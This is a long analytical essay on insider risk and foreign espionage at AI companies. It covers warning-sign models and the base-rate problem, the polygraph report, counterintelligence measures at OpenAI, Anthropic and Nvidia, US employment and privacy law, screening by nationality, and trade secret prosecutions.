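*Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (Shaw and Sellers, 2015) describes a path meant to cover every kind of hostile insider, including spies, leakers, saboteurs and people who attack their coworkers. The path starts with weaknesses a person brings to the job, such as a psychiatric disorder, a drinking problem, a history of breaking rules, or contacts with a hostile group. Stress at home, at work or over money then puts pressure on those weaknesses. The person begins to worry other people by picking arguments, missing work or breaking security rules. Managers ignore this behavior or make it worse by responding clumsily, and eventually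 the person plans and carries out a hostile act.

Shaw and Sellers argue that risk grows as these factors accumulate, roughly in that order. They add that very few employees in any organization show all of them, and that a good manager can help someone leave the path.

Shaw and Sellers draw their figures from several earlier studies of known offenders, not from a single sample of their own. In one study, 20 of 24 convicted American spies had trouble with alcohol. In another, 92 percent of insiders had been through at least one bad experience at work, such as a poor review or a conflict with a colleague, before they gave secrets to a foreign government. Shaw and Sellers have no data on how close to resignation the copying happened. Such data would hardly apply to a spy like Aldrich Ames, who still worked at the CIA when the FBI arrested him.

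Shaw and Sellers illustrate the path with Benedict Arnold, who changed sides in the Revolutionary War; Chelsea Manning, who leaked military files in 2010; and Aaron Alexis, who carried out a mass shooting at the Washington Navy Yard in 2013. A sequence that fits all three may help an investigator organize what they know about a suspect, but it is also broad enough that much of an ordinary workforce would match some of it.

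Shaw's *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security* later added mergers, changes of leadership and the Covid-19 pandemic to the list of stressors. These may well raise the risk across a whole company, but they can't help identify one person because they affect everyone at once.

### The missing comparison group

Both models are based on how many of the people who did something wrong showed a given sign. A company instead needs to know how many of the people who show the sign will go on to steal.

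Of the thieves CERT studied, 23 percent showed signs of dissatisfaction. If 23 percent of honest employees are also visibly unhappy, dissatisfaction doesn't help identify who will steal. If only 5 percent are, it is a useful clue, although more than three-quarters of the thieves didn't show it. Moore and colleagues didn't study honest employees, so we can't tell from their data which is true. The 92 percent figure has the same problem, since most people who stay in a job for a few years will have at least one bad review, stressful spell or argument with a colleague.

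The samples also leave out anyone who was never caught. Moore and colleagues acknowledge these limits, warning that nobody can generalize from their cases "with any degree of confidence," and they present their findings as hypotheses for others to test. Shaw and Sellers also write that the ability to predict who will do harm is "not well established."

### Two thieves among 152 people

Even with a good comparison group, a company would be limited by the base rate, the share of its employees who will steal. Suppose that 3 of 3,000 employees will steal, and that a test based on warning signs flags 80 percent of thieves and 5 percent of everyone else. No one has shown that a test nearly this good exists.

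The test flags 80 percent of the 3 thieves, or 2.4 on average. It also flags 5 percent of the other 2,997 employees, or about 150 people. Each of the roughly 152 people flagged has a 1.6 percent chance of being a thief.

Suppose the company waits and applies the same test only to people who resign. If 300 people leave in a year and the same 3 thieves are among them, the test still flags 2.4 thieves but only about 15 innocent people, so each of the roughly 17 people flagged has about a 14 percent chance of being a thief. The test is no more accurate than before, but resigning is itself a strong warning sign in this example, because every thief does it and only about a tenth of honest employees do.

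| Group tested | People | Thieves in the group | Thieves caught, on average | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a thief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 3,000 | 3 | 2.4 | 150 | 1.6% |
| People leaving | 300 | 3 | 2.4 | 15 | 14% |
| All staff, with one agent who stays | 3,000 | 1 | 0.8 | 150 | 0.5% |
| People with access to the weights, including that agent | 100 | 1 | 0.8 | 5 | 14% |

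This is the main statistical argument for departure monitoring. At a day per person, a security team could check 17 people thoroughly, but checking 152 would take most of a working year. Departure monitoring also gives reviewers better evidence, because they can look at what the person copied instead of guessing from their mood.

The example overstates how well departure monitoring would work. People who are about to resign are often unhappy and already talking to a competitor, so a test based on those signs would flag a much larger share of honest leavers than of honest employees in general. If it flagged 20 percent of honest leavers, the list would grow to about 62 names, and the chance that any one of them was a thief would drop to 4 percent. Also, if the thieves behaved like those CERT studied, only 56 percent would have copied anything in the month around their resignation, so a review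 of that month could detect copying by fewer than 2 of the 3.

An agent who stays never appears on the list of leavers at all. Testing the whole staff for one such person produces about 150 false alarms and a one-in-five chance of missing the agent anyway. The company can do better by concentrating on people with access to its most valuable files, since an intelligence service has every reason to recruit one of them. If the agent is one of 100 people who can reach the weights, the odds are as good as they were for the leavers. (Testing a smaller group helps only if thieves are more common in it. Picking 100 employees at random would cut the number of false alarms, but each alarm would still be just as likely to be false.)

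The figure of 3 thieves in 3,000 is invented, and nobody knows the real one for an AI company. If people commonly take a few useful files to their next job, 3 could be far too low. With 30 thieves, the test would flag about 172 people, of whom 24, or about 14 percent, would be thieves. The problem of low base rates is probably worst for spying for a state, the rarest and most damaging crime.

Supporters of the critical path could also object that they don't rely on a single test. A second test would help a great deal if it were as accurate as the first and independent of it. Only about 9 people would fail both, and about 2 of them would be thieves. But warning signs tend to occur together for innocent reasons. A divorce can lead to debt, drinking and missed work within a few months, so a second sign often adds little information to the first.

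When threats are rare, most alerts from detection software can also be false. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) describes a test of Claude Sonnet 3.7, now an old model, on 385 log entries with 4 threats hidden among them. The model found all 4 but also flagged about 10 percent of the harmless entries, so only about 9 percent of its alerts were real. Overall accuracy scores can hide a high false-alarm rate. In *OrgForge-IT*, two models had identical scores for their verdicts, yet one wrongly flagged 2 percent of ordinary employees and the other 81 percent.

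### The polygraph report

The classic study of this problem is *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), by the National Research Council, the research arm of the US National Academies. The government was using lie detectors to look for spies among its own staff, and the council examined whether that made sense.

The National Research Council considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees of national security agencies, 10 of them spies. It assumed a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, although it thought real polygraphs did worse. If the test were set to catch 8 of the 10 spies, about 1,600 loyal employees would also fail, or 200 for every spy caught. The same test would work well on criminal suspects, because half of them might be guilty. The council calculated that the base rate, the share of guilty people among those tested, mattered far more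 than the test's accuracy or how strictly examiners scored it.

An agency can score a polygraph test more leniently, and several seemed to do so. In one set of 8,784 Defense Department examinations, only 290 people showed a significant reaction or disclosed something of substance. With scoring that lenient, most spies would pass, and the National Research Council worried that officials treated anyone who passed as cleared. It estimated that Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, would probably have passed three such tests in fifteen years without trying to beat them.

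The council accepted that polygraphs might deter some people and prompt others to confess, but it found little research on deterrence. It called the overall evidence on accuracy "scanty and scientifically weak" and concluded that agencies shouldn't rely on the test to screen employees. In 2006 the Energy Department stopped using polygraphs to screen staff unless it had a specific cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Most private employers in the United States can't legally use polygraphs for routine screening, but the council noted that its arithmetic applies to any method of similar accuracy, which would include a score based on warning signs.

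### Newer studies with comparison groups

Researchers have recently begun to compare problem employees with ordinary ones. The most useful study so far is a Swedish one, *Psychological assessments predict insider threat risk-mitigation measures, but only marginally* (Lilja-Lolax, Alm and Annell, 2026). It began with people who volunteered for military training between 2010 and 2017, all of whom had taken psychological assessments before they joined. By the end of 2023, investigators had found that 650 of them had security problems serious enough to require a formal decision. The researchers compared these 650 with two control groups of the same size.

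The assessments predicted very little. A general rating of psychological functioning, which covered emotional stability and social skills, had no significant link with later trouble. People the psychologists judged more suitable for command had somewhat lower odds of an investigation, but that link mostly disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors. Sex was the most consistent predictor, and women had roughly 60 to 75 percent lower odds than men. Age also mattered, mainly for problems that predated the assessment, probably because older applicants had had more time to get into trouble.

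Few of the security investigations the study tracked concerned anything like spying. In 72 percent of cases, investigators had found only criminal behavior, most often involving drugs or violence. Everyone in the study had passed a basic security check, so it may have left out the people who looked riskiest at the start. An AI company that screens its applicants carefully would have the same difficulty, since it would already have rejected the obvious risks.

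Personality looks more promising in *Personality and situational predictors of insider threat* (Forsyth, Ewens and Anglim, 2026), which surveyed 470 people on how likely they would be to commit fraud, sabotage or espionage in imagined situations. People who scored high for traits such as manipulativeness and callousness were considerably more willing. Imagining that their employer had betrayed them made people more willing to commit fraud or sabotage, but slightly less willing to spy. The espionage result fits the CERT finding that dissatisfaction was rare among ambitious leaders, and suggests that a grudge is the wrong sign to look for in a spy.

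Still, the respondents were anonymous volunteers with no reason to lie about a crime they hadn't committed. A job applicant would answer more carefully, and none of the situations involved taking code to a new employer.

*Developing an 'Insider Language Index' as a composite measure* (Martlew, Ball and colleagues, 2025) analyzed interviews with 54 people who had just taken part in a workplace simulation. The organizers had told nine of them to act as insiders. Those nine referred to themselves more than the others did, and used more words connected with negative emotion and mental effort. But one in six people in the simulation was an insider, probably a much higher share than in a real workplace, and someone worried about a deadline or a sick parent might talk similarly.

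None of this research follows a large group of engineers for years to see who steals. Such a study would be hard to run because, at a rate of 3 thieves per 3,000 people, even a very large company would have too few cases to analyze.

### What false alarms cost

The 150 innocent people in the example may not be easy to replace. The National Research Council warned that screening could push valuable employees to resign, make those who stayed less productive, and discourage good candidates from applying. At one point the CIA had several hundred unresolved polygraph results. The officers involved were in effect suspended, some for years, and morale suffered badly. An AI company that suspended 150 researchers in this way would probably lose many of them, and what they know, to competitors.

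Relying on warning signs would put disproportionate suspicion on foreign-born staff. Shaw and Sellers list travel to, or emigration from, places associated with an adversary as a possible sign. This has some basis, because Xu Yanjun, the Chinese intelligence officer who recruited aviation engineers, looked for people with ties to China. But leading AI companies employ many researchers who were born abroad and visit their families, so the sign would flag hundreds of people to find one or two thieves. It would also miss many thefts, since three-quarters of those in CERT's sample had no foreign beneficiary. Singling people out by national origin can break discrimination law as well.

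Suspicion can also discourage the reports a company depends on. In cases where Moore and colleagues could tell who had discovered a theft, non-technical employees had done so 72 percent of the time. Coworkers noticed something odd, or a customer or other informant got in touch. Shaw and Sellers note that people already hesitate to report a colleague because they don't want to ruin a career or face retaliation. They will hesitate more if they have seen a false report end badly. Similarly, an engineer who gets a strange consulting offer from abroad may delete the message if telling the security team means becoming a suspect, and the company then never learns that someone is recruiting its staff.

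Critics inside the company could attract suspicion too. Shaw describes software that searches employees' messages for unusual levels of anger, blame and victimhood. The OpenAI employees who spent years warning executives about weak security may well have sounded angry, and the company could have investigated them as likely thieves when they were trying to protect it.

### Using signs to offer help

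Most defenders of these models don't propose accusing anyone because of a warning sign. Shaw and Sellers want investigators to use the critical path to set priorities among people who have already come to their attention. TechTarget recommends that security managers use the CERT models to work out which jobs are most exposed to theft, and cautions that the models can't be used to trap employees.

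A mild response answers much of the objection from base rates, because it makes a false alarm less harmful. If a manager asks 152 people how they are doing and offers help to those who need it, the 150 innocent ones lose nothing and some of them benefit. A quiet check of recent file transfers is more intrusive but still far from an accusation. How much evidence the company needs depends on what it plans to do in response. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026), a mathematical study of decoy files as traps for insiders, similarly finds that the best threshold for raising an alarm depends on how the harm of accusing an innocent person compares with the harm of leaving a thief in place.

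A gentle response may also prevent some harm. Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer who lost his job for monitoring executives' messages and hacked the company several years later. He said his motive was the rude and humiliating way security staff had treated him. This is one man's excuse, and the case concerns revenge more than theft. Shaw writes that therapy often reduces risk but warns managers not to assume that an employee in therapy is safe, because in many cases therapy has failed to prevent insider acts. No controlled study has shown that offering support reduces the theft of trade secrets.

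The offer also has to be genuine. If employees learn that a talk with a counselor leads to a search of their laptop, they will stop talking to counselors. A company can reduce this risk by having people outside the security team handle health and personal matters, and by searching only in response to conduct involving files or access.

None of this would have much effect on a capable agent with a settled life and a good performance record, who gives a manager no reason to offer help. The company is more likely to catch that person through the files they open, or through a colleague who wonders why they keep asking about another team's work.

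## What a private company can and cannot do against a foreign intelligence service

An employee with a concern needs someone to report it to, and that person needs to know what the company may lawfully do next. An AI company can vet its staff, monitor its own systems and search its own premises, but it can't tap a suspect's phone, search a home or look up what the CIA knows about a foreign recruiter. Corporate counterintelligence therefore consists mostly of noticing unusual activity early and reporting it to the government while the evidence still exists.

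### From the job application to the FBI

Vetting starts with confirming identity. In a securities filing before its stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that people "seeking employment under false identities" had targeted it and that it expected more of them, according to Constantin. An ordinary background check can miss such a person because a stolen identity comes with its real owner's clean record. The company has to confirm that the record belongs to the applicant. It can inspect identity documents in person, reach a former manager through the old employer's switchboard instead of a number the applicant supplied, and make sure that the person who turns up for work is the one it interviewed. These checks don't help with an honest employee whom a foreign service approaches later. Anthropic also warned in the filing that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on staff after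 they join.

Travel and contact reporting is meant to cover that later period. Employees tell the security team about certain trips in advance, take a loaner laptop with nothing sensitive on it, and have a short conversation when they return. They also report approaches from strangers, such as an invitation to give a paid lecture or a consulting offer of the kind the 2026 bulletins describe. A single report rarely means much, but if four engineers on one team hear from the same university in a month, the company learns that somebody is interested in that team and can warn the rest of it. Reporting detects approaches much better than it detects recruited insiders, who will not report their own contacts.

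Staff have to recognize an approach before they can report it. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, relays advice from Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative. An approach rarely opens with a request for secrets, O'Neill said, and may begin at a conference, over drinks or on a dating app. The signs include a relationship that moves unusually fast, persistent questions about sensitive business, requests to meet influential colleagues, and encouragement to keep things secret. (The first of these also describes plenty of ordinary romances.)

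A sweep is a search for hidden devices. A radio scan reveals a bug while it is transmitting. Another instrument detects electronic components even in a device that is switched off, but it also reacts to ordinary electronics, so it is little use for finding a recorder behind a television, and someone has to look there. If the recorder at OpenAI only stored sound, a radio scan would have missed it. OpenAI believes the device had been in place for about two days when staff found it, so a monthly sweep would probably have missed it too. A quick look around the room before each sensitive meeting would have been more likely to find it.

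A security team can plant decoy files, which are fake documents with tempting names, in places where nobody's work should lead. Opening one sets off an alert. Decoys should cause fewer false alarms than software that judges ordinary behavior, although some employees are nosy, and an AI agent told to search a folder will read everything in it. Decoys won't catch a spy who takes only files they need for their work at the lab. If a less careful spy steals one, it can do some damage to the intelligence service they work for, because a plausible but wrong training recipe could waste months of computing time.

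When something looks wrong, the company has to begin its internal investigation quietly. A small team, usually working under a lawyer, copies the relevant logs before the system deletes them. It compares what the employee opened with what the job required, then checks badge records and company messages. The company can then question the employee, but the Twitter and GE cases suggest calling the FBI first if a foreign government may be involved.

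The FBI can get search warrants, follow a suspect and direct an employee who has been approached to work against the recruiter, as it did with David Zheng. A company that brings in the FBI loses some control, because agents may ask it to leave a suspect in place for weeks and don't have to tell it what they find. The company can move its most valuable files out of the suspect's reach in the meantime, but a sudden change could warn the suspect.

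### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are doing

All three companies have begun to do some of this. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off parts of its offices, according to the Financial Times reporting that Constantin summarizes. Its private and public meeting rooms are in separate areas with different access rules. Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, has been its head of corporate security since August 2025. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building in Menlo Park that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic has recruited people from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles, in which they monitor its employees.

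If Alfozan did keep turning up near a conference room he had no authority to enter, the closed areas address a weakness his case exposed. A turnstile would refuse his badge, and a refused badge is much easier to notice than someone wandering nearby. It wouldn't stop an executive's assistant or anyone else with a reason to be there.

OpenAI's staff briefings cover romantic approaches. The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026), relaying The Wall Street Journal, describes a historical case from the briefings. Russian operatives sent women with champagne to American diplomats' hotel rooms, and later alternated between women and men to see what worked. AI companies also expect staff to use privacy screens on public transit and to wipe whiteboards so that cleaners can't read them. The training also warns against wearing company-branded clothing. These habits cost almost nothing and help protect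 algorithmic insights.

Anthropic requires several employees to authorize access to core datasets, according to The Korea Daily. Huxiu reports that the company recruits separately for someone to track hacking groups that target AI companies and cloud servers, and for someone to conduct sensitive interviews with staff. OpenAI's advertisement for a senior investigator covers much of both jobs, including hunting for threats, reviewing hardware and software suppliers, and dealing with the police when necessary. In early 2024, OpenAI also advertised for an insider-risk investigator with three years of experience, at a salary of $140,000 to $275,000.

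Ma reports that Nvidia hired 16 people for counterintelligence work in 2026. (Ma also treats the Revelio Labs figures for Anthropic and OpenAI as hires, while Huxiu treats them as job openings.) Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, is on OpenAI's board, and David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, is on Anthropic's national security advisory council. Such people know whom to call in Washington and what a serious threat looks like, but they don't review logs.

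There is little public evidence on whether any of these measures has stopped a theft. Most descriptions of them come from the companies and from unnamed people who know their plans. Huxiu reports that testers in a vulnerability test needed no more than 12 hours to reach meeting notes and pay information through a third-party system used by Anthropic. The incident suggests that an office can be easier to secure than everything connected to it, and turnstiles offer limited protection for notes that can be read through an outside system.

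### What American law forbids

A government agency investigating a suspected spy has powers that a company lacks, and ordinary employment and privacy laws limit what the company can do instead.

| What a company may want to do | Main law | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Give lie-detector tests | Employee Polygraph Protection Act | Bars most private employers from routine testing |
| Buy a background report | Fair Credit Reporting Act | Requires notice and written permission, and a copy for the applicant before a rejection based on it |
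| Listen to conversations | Federal Wiretap Act; California Invasion of Privacy Act | Federal law generally requires one participant's consent; California requires everyone's for a confidential conversation |
| Break into a thief's computer | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Makes unauthorized access a crime, with no exception for victims |
| Reject people because of where they come from | Title VII of the Civil Rights Act | Bars discrimination by national origin in hiring, firing and assignments |
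| Hire only citizens | Immigration and Nationality Act | Bars most citizenship requirements unless a law, regulation, executive order or government contract demands them |

The polygraph law has an exception for a company investigating a specific loss. The company can ask an employee to take a test if the employee had access to what went missing and the company has reasonable suspicion, which it must explain in writing. The employee may refuse, and the company can't fire anyone solely for refusing or failing the test. According to Huxiu, some security professionals recommend checking people's finances and social contacts, and even using lie detectors. A company in the United States could seldom use lie detectors, but the National Research Council's findings on polygraphs suggest that it loses little as a result.

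The rules on background reports delay a company more than they stop it. Once a company suspects misconduct, it can hire outside investigators without asking the employee's permission, though it has to give the employee a summary if it acts on the findings. The greater limit is that a screening firm can find court records, old employers and debts, but can't search intelligence files and may have no reliable way to check records in another country.

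Prosecutors charged Alfozan under the federal wiretap law, which also restricts OpenAI, his former employer. OpenAI can normally read messages on its own systems because it runs them and can require users to consent to monitoring. It can't open an employee's personal WhatsApp account, where prosecutors say Alfozan talked to the Saudi royal. It also couldn't have responded to a suspicious conversation by hiding its own recorder in the room without everyone's consent. OpenAI installed a camera, which raises fewer legal problems in a conference room if it doesn't record sound.

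If a lab finds a copy of its stolen weights on someone else's server abroad, it cannot legally "hack back" by logging in with a guessed password and deleting them. That would be a US federal crime, and probably a crime in the other country too. The server might belong to a hospital that the thieves had also hacked, and the thieves could already have made another copy. The lab may block, isolate and mislead intruders on its own network, and it can ask the hosting company or a court for help with the rest. In 2021, for example, a federal judge let Microsoft take control of websites that a Chinese hacking group was using.

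### What the government can tell a company

An intelligence agency may know that a consultancy is a front, or that an engineer has met a foreign officer. If that information is classified, the agency can normally share it only with people who have a security clearance and need it for government-approved work. A company can't buy a clearance for its security chief. Even a former CIA officer in that job would need a government sponsor to regain the access they lost on leaving the agency.

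A company with no staff who hold security clearances can't learn the names of suspected intelligence officers if they are classified, or how the government identified them. It may not hear that the FBI is investigating one of its employees. Officials can leave out the classified details and simply warn the company, for example, to be careful with a particular investor. The company then has to decide how much to disrupt its business over a warning without evidence.

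Having one cleared investigator solves only part of this problem. Suppose she learns in a classified briefing that an engineer met a Chinese officer in Lisbon. She can't tell an uncleared chief executive, or put it in a memo recommending that the company fire the engineer. She could search the engineer's logs for grounds for dismissal that she is allowed to share, but even that may need permission from the agency that briefed her if the search could reveal what the agency knows.

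The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits when they share technical signs of an attack, such as malicious software and the internet addresses attackers use, with the government or one another. Companies must first remove personal details unrelated to the threat. The act was written for hacking, so it gives much less protection to a lab that wants to warn a competitor about a suspicious job applicant. If Anthropic turns away someone using a false identity, that person can apply to OpenAI the next day, and Anthropic's lawyers may worry about a defamation suit if it passes on the name.

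Even this limited protection is unreliable. The act expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived it about six weeks later for only a few months. Congress later extended it to 30 September 2026, so a company that shares data after that date needs to check whether the protection is in force.

The FBI handles most contact with companies through its field offices, where agents give briefings and take reports. NPR reported in October 2026 that those offices were short of counterintelligence agents. *FBI's spy hunting squads hit with deep cuts* (Lucas, 2026) attributes the shortage to the administration's focus on violent crime and immigration. The Yeshiva World's *FBI SECURITY CRISIS* cites five people familiar with the matter, who said that counterintelligence squads in many of the 56 field offices had filled only 50 to 60 percent of their authorized positions. Several offices had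 reportedly halved the number of these squads. The FBI disputes the account.

Marcus's *‘Patel needs to wake up’* also reports warnings from former senior agents that the reassignments leave the country open to espionage. A letter from the Office of Representative Krishnamoorthi cites former agents who said that specialists on hostile countries were rotating through immigration cases. But the letter relies on press reports, so it adds little independent evidence.

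A shortage of agents would affect some kinds of help more than others. The FBI arrested Alfozan nine days after OpenAI staff found the recorder, so it does not seem to have been too busy to respond, but OpenAI had a device and a film to give it. The operation against Xu Yanjun took about five months from the first interview with Zheng to the arrest in Belgium, and it depended on agents with the time to run a cooperating witness. If squads really are half empty, a lab with only a vague suspicion is likely to wait longest.

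Companies may also be losing government help in identifying wider espionage campaigns. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center, a US agency, combines intelligence from many sources to identify these campaigns, including Chinese efforts to recruit scientists and technical workers. No company could do this alone, because each sees only the approaches made to its own staff. GovExec (2025) reported that officials expected severe budget cuts at the center, which had already gone from five directors to one.

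In late September 2026, the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with AI companies, Nextgov reported. An executive order can direct agencies to brief companies or sponsor more clearances, but neither an order nor a voluntary accord can suspend the polygraph or wiretap laws, which only Congress can change.

### Nvidia and the Megaspeed executive

Nvidia makes the chips on which most AI companies train their models. In November 2026, an espionage allegation emerged involving its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore customer that rents out computing power on Nvidia chips. According to *What Is Megaspeed?* (2026), the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed the Megaspeed executive had agreed to gather information for China's Ministry of State Security. Surveillance had reportedly detected her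 passing information to Beijing.

The officials are anonymous, prosecutors haven't charged her, and China denies any espionage. Huang has admitted to an affair with her, but that doesn't establish that she was working for anyone. Nvidia says it has no reason to believe that company secrets or national security were compromised.

Huang stepped down on 12 November and returned on 23 November, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia's board made a U-turn on Jensen Huang* (2026). Ma (2026) reported in *Nvidia stock soars 30% on Jensen Huang's return as CEO* that the board said it had heard from senior levels of the US government and was confident that his return "poses no national security risk." President Trump made a similar statement. Both statements concern the risk of having Huang in the job and leave open what the Megaspeed executive was doing.

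*Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia as questions swirl about Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the executive is also suspected of helping to divert chips to China, and that the US government has blacklisted Megaspeed, which now needs a special license to do business in the United States. CBS News' *A look at the investigations involving Nvidia, Jensen Huang and Megaspeed* reports that lawmakers and states are asking whether Nvidia itself evaded the export rules. Export violations and espionage can occur together, but evidence of either one doesn't establish the other.

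Nvidia could have investigated the chips without knowing anything about spies. A seller can ask who owns a customer, whether the customer has enough paying clients to need what it orders, and whether the chips are still in the building where the customer said it would install them. The seller might learn that the customer was reselling chips, but would be very unlikely to learn that one of the customer's executives reported to an intelligence service.

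The relationship was harder for the company to detect. Nvidia's board could learn of it only if Huang disclosed it, someone else reported it, or the government warned them. If the reports are accurate, the evidence that she was an agent came from surveillance that no company may lawfully conduct. US officials had raised concerns about the relationship, according to Ma, while Huang continued to meet Trump and senior members of the administration. If officials had wanted to warn Nvidia, choosing whom to tell would have been awkward, because they usually brief a company's chief executive first. A director with a security clearance would help, but still couldn't show the evidence to the rest of the board.

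An ordinary conflict-of-interest rule would help more than any attempt to identify spies. Executives would have to tell a board committee about a close personal relationship with anyone at a customer, supplier or competitor, and someone else would then take over the account. The committee wouldn't need to decide whether the other person worked for a government. Like contact reporting, the rule depends on people disclosing relationships they may want to hide.

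It also depends on someone being willing to confront the boss. O'Neill said that by the time a security professional speaks up, the executive may be too emotionally involved to listen. Huxiu points out that security teams have no veto over executives and estimates that about 90 percent of companies ignore the risk, though that figure sounds more like a guess than a measurement. Companies do have an incentive to ignore it, as Nvidia's 30 percent share price rise on Huang's return shows.

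### Screening people by nationality

A company that can't see employees' secret contacts may be tempted to judge them by something it can see, such as citizenship, and the case for doing so has some merit. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work. The government can also pressure employees who have no sympathy for it by threatening relatives who still live in China. Xu mostly approached people with ties to China. The US government normally reserves security clearances for citizens.

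Suppose, as a made-up example, that 1,000 people at a company have sensitive access and 380 of them are Chinese nationals. Suppose also that 1 in 1,000 Chinese nationals would become an agent, compared with 1 in 10,000 of the others. The company should then expect 0.38 agents in the first group and 0.062 in the second. Excluding every Chinese national would remove about 86 percent of the expected agents. It would also remove 38 percent of the people with sensitive access, and about 999 in 1,000 of those removed would never have become agents.

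The share is plausible. MacroPolo, a think tank, found that 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their undergraduate degrees in China, slightly more than in the United States. The tenfold difference in risk is made up, and it wouldn't last, because a service that could no longer place or recruit Chinese nationals would try harder with everyone else. Abouammo, who helped Saudi Arabia from inside Twitter, was an American citizen.

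The law rules out most screening of employees by national origin or citizenship. Title VII has a national security exception, but it covers only jobs subject to a formal government security program, so a company's own security concerns don't qualify. An executive order that created such a program for AI companies could bring some jobs within the exception. The immigration law's ban on citizenship requirements protects citizens, refugees and many permanent residents, but not people on temporary work visas. Title VII still protects those visa holders from discrimination by national origin.

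Export controls are the main reason a company may have to consider nationality. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country, so the company may need a license first. The rule covers particular technologies and doesn't justify a general preference for citizens. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department found that the company had placed unlawful extra demands on noncitizens in its export checks.

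The best evidence of how broad suspicion affects researchers comes from the China Initiative, a Justice Department program that ran from November 2018 to February 2022. Its stated purpose was to counter economic espionage and trade secret theft. In 2021, MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases and 148 defendants. Nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter had been convicted. The conviction rate was low partly because some cases were still open and some defendants were abroad. Only about a quarter of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Many of the others concerned academics who hadn't disclosed Chinese funding or jobs, and several of those prosecutions failed. When the department ended the program, it said it had found no sign that bias had driven the prosecutions but accepted that the program had created a harmful perception of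 bias.

*Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities. About 72 percent didn't feel safe as academic researchers. Of those who had held federal grants, 45 percent wanted to avoid applying for more, yet 89 percent of all respondents wanted to contribute to American leadership in science. Frightened people may have been more likely to answer, and the pandemic and general hostility toward China would also have affected respondents. Company engineers are in a different position because they don't apply for grants and because competitors, some of them in China, want to hire them.

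A lab's most immediate loss would probably be employees' reports of approaches by foreign intelligence services, because those with family in China are the most likely to be approached and would have the most to fear from reporting it.

A company can lawfully ask staff about their conduct and their exposure to outside pressure if it asks everyone in the same job. It could require all staff who can reach the weights to report foreign travel, outside income, approaches from strangers and pressure on relatives. An engineer from Ohio with a new consulting client in Singapore would fill in the same form as a colleague from Shanghai going home for a wedding. The company would still have to be careful about how it used the reports, because people born abroad would file more of them.

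## Whether prosecution and trade secret law deter either kind of thief

American prosecutors can charge people who steal trade secrets, and companies can sue them. Both threats should worry an engineer who wants to keep working in California, even though few thieves face criminal charges, but should worry an intelligence officer in Nanjing much less. There is a long public record of how courts have dealt with thieves, but very little research on whether those cases have deterred others.

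### Two crimes for the same theft

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two federal crimes: theft of trade secrets (section 1832 of the US criminal code), which is charged more often, and economic espionage (section 1831), which carries heavier penalties. Both cover stealing, copying, uploading and knowingly receiving a secret, as well as attempts and conspiracies. The main differences in the table come from the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024).

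| | Theft of trade secrets (1832) | Economic espionage (1831) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is meant to benefit | Anyone other than the owner | A foreign government, its agent, or an organization it substantially controls |
| Kind of benefit | Economic | Any, including strategic or reputational |
| Harm to the owner | The thief must intend it or know it will happen | Not required |
| Link to commerce | The secret must relate to a product or service used, or meant for use, in commerce | Not required |
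| Maximum prison term per count | 10 years | 15 years |
| Maximum fine for a person | $250,000, or twice the gain or loss if that is more | $5 million, or twice the gain or loss if that is more |

In 2012 an appeals court overturned the conviction of Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer who took trading software from Goldman Sachs. The bank used the software itself and never meant to sell it, so the court found that the software lacked the link to commerce that section 1832 required. Congress amended the law that December to close this gap. Without the change, section 1832 might not have protected an AI company's private training code.

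A thief can break either law without copying a file. The Justice Department has argued that memorizing a secret and then misusing it is enough. But employees may still use the general skills they learned in a job, and the department admits that physical evidence of copying helps it answer the defense that "great minds think alike." The law therefore gives some protection to a training method that a researcher has memorized, but that protection is much harder to enforce in court.

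One appeals court ruled that a person can be guilty of attempted theft if they believed the file they stole was a trade secret, even if it wasn't. That would help a company that used a decoy file to catch a thief. Another appeals court was less sure.

### Proving that a government would benefit

If a thief meant to help a company in China, prosecutors seeking an economic espionage conviction must also show that a foreign government substantially owned, controlled or sponsored the company, and that the thief intended or knew that the state would benefit. The records that would settle the first point are often in the foreign country. The second depends on what the thief was thinking, sometimes years earlier.

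Ding's case depended on whether he intended to benefit a Chinese state body. Before the trial, Judge Chhabria agreed with the appeals court in the GE turbine case that a foreign government need not have sponsored the theft. He also ruled that Ding need not have handed anything over, Courthouse News reported. But he repeatedly questioned the timing. According to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of Chinese economic espionage charges*, he called it a "real stretch" to conclude that Ding already had that intent when he uploaded Google's files in spring 2023. Adams and Brown (2026) add in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that even a defendant's ineptitude can weaken the proof of intent.

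A self-motivated insider will often steal first and look for backers afterwards, which makes the theft harder to prosecute. Someone recruited by an intelligence service should be easier to convict if investigators can find messages between the two, but a competent service tries not to leave any. The FBI overcame this problem in the Xu Yanjun case by having David Zheng keep talking to Xu, who supplied much of the evidence himself.

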